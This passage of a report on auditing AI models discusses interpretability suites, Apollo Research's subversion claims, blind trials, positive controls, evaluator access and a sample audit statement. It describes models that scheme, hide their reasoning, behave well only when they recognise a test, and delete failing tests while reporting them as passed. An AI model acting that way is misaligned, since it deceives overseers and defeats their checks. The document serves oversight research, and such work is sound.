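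A claim that an assistant has no flaw of a certain kind covers more than one behaviour. "Misreporting its own work", for example, includes inventing a source and concealing that it deleted a file. The test models have to represent this whole range, but they will not include a form of misreporting that nobody has thought of. For now, a suite could at best support such a claim about narrow kinds of flaw where the assistant's answers can be checked, such as quoting fees that contradict a price list.

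No suite can support the claim that a model has no harmful goals. A model could have goals that nobody has thought of, researchers cannot draw a fair sample of models with harmful goals, and people disagree about which goals are harmful. Interviews, behavioural tests and training records cannot establish the claim either. An auditor can instead report which goals the team searched for and how often the same search found planted goals.

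### What a suite could add to Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four narrower claims that developers should be able to make confidently if they are to keep building more advanced AI safely. The claims concern subversion, which here means a model's attempts to undermine the methods developers use to align and control it or its successors.

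| Claim | Main evidence | What a test of internals could add |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert | Training data, reward signals, records of the developer's decisions | Points in training at which the model changed |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert | Behavioural tests and attempts to provoke subversion | Signs that the model recognised a test, and ways to make it behave as if the test were real |
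| The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally | Complete logs of its actions | Probe scores, if the company recorded them at the time |
| Developers would detect subversive reasoning | Trials of the company's monitoring on known cases | Signs of reasoning that the model does not write down |

A suite can contribute most to the claim about test results. Apollo Research notes that when Anthropic suppressed internal signals related to evaluation awareness in two of its models, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. The steering made a behavioural test more informative without anyone having to infer the models' goals from their activations. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same controls as a company's own staff.

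Auditors would mainly need records to determine whether training rewarded subversion. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a model could scheme undetected at the end of training if it chose its moments well and evaluators could not understand its reasoning. The tendency might have been visible earlier, before further training hid it. Apollo, which plans to offer such assessments, proposes testing intermediate checkpoints. A developer could run a fixed set of tests sent by the evaluator, and a push-button suite would be a good fit for this. Apollo considers it strictly more useful for evaluators to query the checkpoints directly and adapt their tests, but says developers could start with the fixed version immediately.

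Apollo also suggests a small pilot in which evaluators pick two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and examine only the training data used between them. A suite could help find such a pair, but it could not show whether training rewarded the model for scheming, because that requires records of what the model did during training and how the developer's system scored it.

A developer's staff may notice sinister reasoning in a model and add examples of nicer reasoning to the training data. Each repair may be sensible, but Apollo warns that repeating the process many times becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning. The same could happen if the developer made repairs in response to a suite's scores, and an auditor would need a log of those repairs to notice.

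A test of the finished model cannot show what its copies did inside the company months earlier. For that, the auditor needs logs of the copies' activity and a way to check that the logs are complete, as METR had to do after the Hugging Face attack.

The claim that developers would detect subversive reasoning depends on the sensitivity of their monitoring. Evaluators can test this by planting known cases and counting how many the monitoring misses, whether it uses text, activations or both.

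### How to qualify a suite

The makers of a medical test have to show that it works for a stated use, such as detecting one disease rather than illness in general, before doctors rely on it. An interpretability suite could go through a similar qualification to put the conditions for relying on its results into practice.

The stated use should name the flaw, the type of model and the decision the result will inform. For example, "checking whether a retrained coding assistant still misreports failed tests" is specific enough to test.

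An independent body would then run a blind trial on flawed and sound models that the suite's makers have never seen. The makers would fix the prompts and thresholds beforehand. The flawed models should come from several construction methods, and some should behave well whenever they recognise a test. The sound models should include some with odd but harmless habits, like the double negatives that produced misleading probe results in the UK sandbagging game.

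The body should publish the suite's misses for each type of flaw, because a high overall success rate can hide a type that the suite usually misses. It should also publish how much these misses overlap with those of ordinary behavioural tests, to test Nanda's suggestion that a weak tool adds value when it makes different mistakes.

Each audit also needs positive controls, which are samples known to contain what the test looks for. The auditor could plant a flaw in several copies of the audited model, mix them with untouched copies, and run the suite on all of them without telling its operators which is which. If the suite misses the planted flaws, its clean result on the real model should not count. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a suite that catches only half of flawed models would still catch three out of three one time in eight.

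A suite needs to be requalified for each new model. Refitting its instruments can create a blind spot that the previous trial could not have revealed, as happened with Bersia and Gaintseva's activation oracles. A small update might require only new controls, while a model with a different design would require another blind trial. This makes an automated suite somewhat less appealing. The suite might run overnight, but planting flaws in dozens of copies of a company's largest model could take researchers weeks and a lot of computing power.

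A qualification should expire on a set date, and sooner if someone finds a way to game the suite. It could also expire after one developer has used the suite a certain number of times, because of the gradual leak that Amodei describes.

### Reviewing the science behind the tests

A trial can show that a suite works on the test models without showing that its makers understand why. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

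Small choices can cause such conflicts. Lee and colleagues used activation patching to test unlearning. Lan and colleagues point out that measuring the effect of patching with probabilities, instead of the scores they are computed from, can change which components seem most important.

An auditor could ask a suite's makers to run each tool on a randomised model or with scrambled labels, where it should fail. The makers should also report unfavourable cases alongside good ones and confirm correlations by intervening in the model.

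Because peer review happens once, Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can keep adding replications, criticisms and negative results after publication. Guidelines would develop from the practices that prove useful there. They also propose a system that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If a replication showed that a deception probe responds to fictional settings, the system could identify every audit that relied on the probe.

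This is a position paper, and the platform would depend on volunteer researchers. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

### Secure access to a company's model

Qualifying a suite requires more access to the model than running it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. The lowest gives evaluators black-box access and little information, and might suit a minor update. The middle level adds limited access to internals and substantial information about the model, and is for releases with significant jumps in capability. The highest gives evaluators full access to activations and lets them fine-tune the model, and might suit cases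 in which the release depends on the evaluation. An auditor might be able to run some suites at the middle level, but would need the highest level to plant positive controls, because that requires fine-tuning.

Companies worry that such access could expose trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes preventing this with a "glass-box" arrangement, in which the model runs on hardware that protects data even while processing it. Evaluators would request measurements through a standard interface that never reveals the weights, and controls on output would limit how much information they could take away. According to the proposal, the secure hardware is ready for production use, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

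The arrangement would work well for a fixed suite, because the company could approve its measurements in advance. But an investigator who wants to follow up an odd result may need a measurement that nobody has approved. The interface rules therefore have to allow requests for new measurements, or the security system will limit every audit to a fixed set.

### A sample audit statement

One of Apollo's findings shows how carefully auditors have to word their conclusions and others have to read them. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reported no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines". In the same month, about 5% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack were running that model. Both statements can be true, because the finding compares the model with others that may be risky too.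 Shortening it to "no scheming found" would change its meaning.

An auditor of the imaginary coding assistant might write:

> We examined version 5.2 from 9 to 20 November 2026, with its standard instructions and tools, to see whether it still deletes failing tests and reports that they passed, as version 5.1 did. We found no false reports in 3,000 coding tasks, and the interpretability suite did not flag the model. In an earlier blind trial, the suite caught 37 of 40 models with this flaw and wrongly flagged 2 of 40 sound models. If the 40 flawed models count as independent cases, the suite's true miss rate could be as high as 18%. All three misses were among the five models that behaved honestly whenever they recognised a test. During this audit, the suite flagged all five copies of version 5.2 in which we had planted the flaw, and none of five untouched copies. The developer told us that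 it had not trained the model on the suite's scores, but we did not see the training records and could not confirm this. We also did not examine logs of the model's use inside the company. We draw no conclusion about other forms of deception or about hidden goals. This statement lapses on 20 May 2027, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or changes its instructions or tools.

A regulator can apply these figures to its own estimate of how likely the flaw was before the test, rather than the auditor's. If it thought there was a 30% chance that the flaw had survived the retraining, the suite's clean result would lower that to about 3%, or to about 8% if the true miss rate is 18%. But a regulator mainly worried about a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test should use the suite's record on that type, which is two caught out of five. The same clean result would then lower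 a 30% chance only to about 21%, and the regulator would have good reason to ask for the training records before approving the release.
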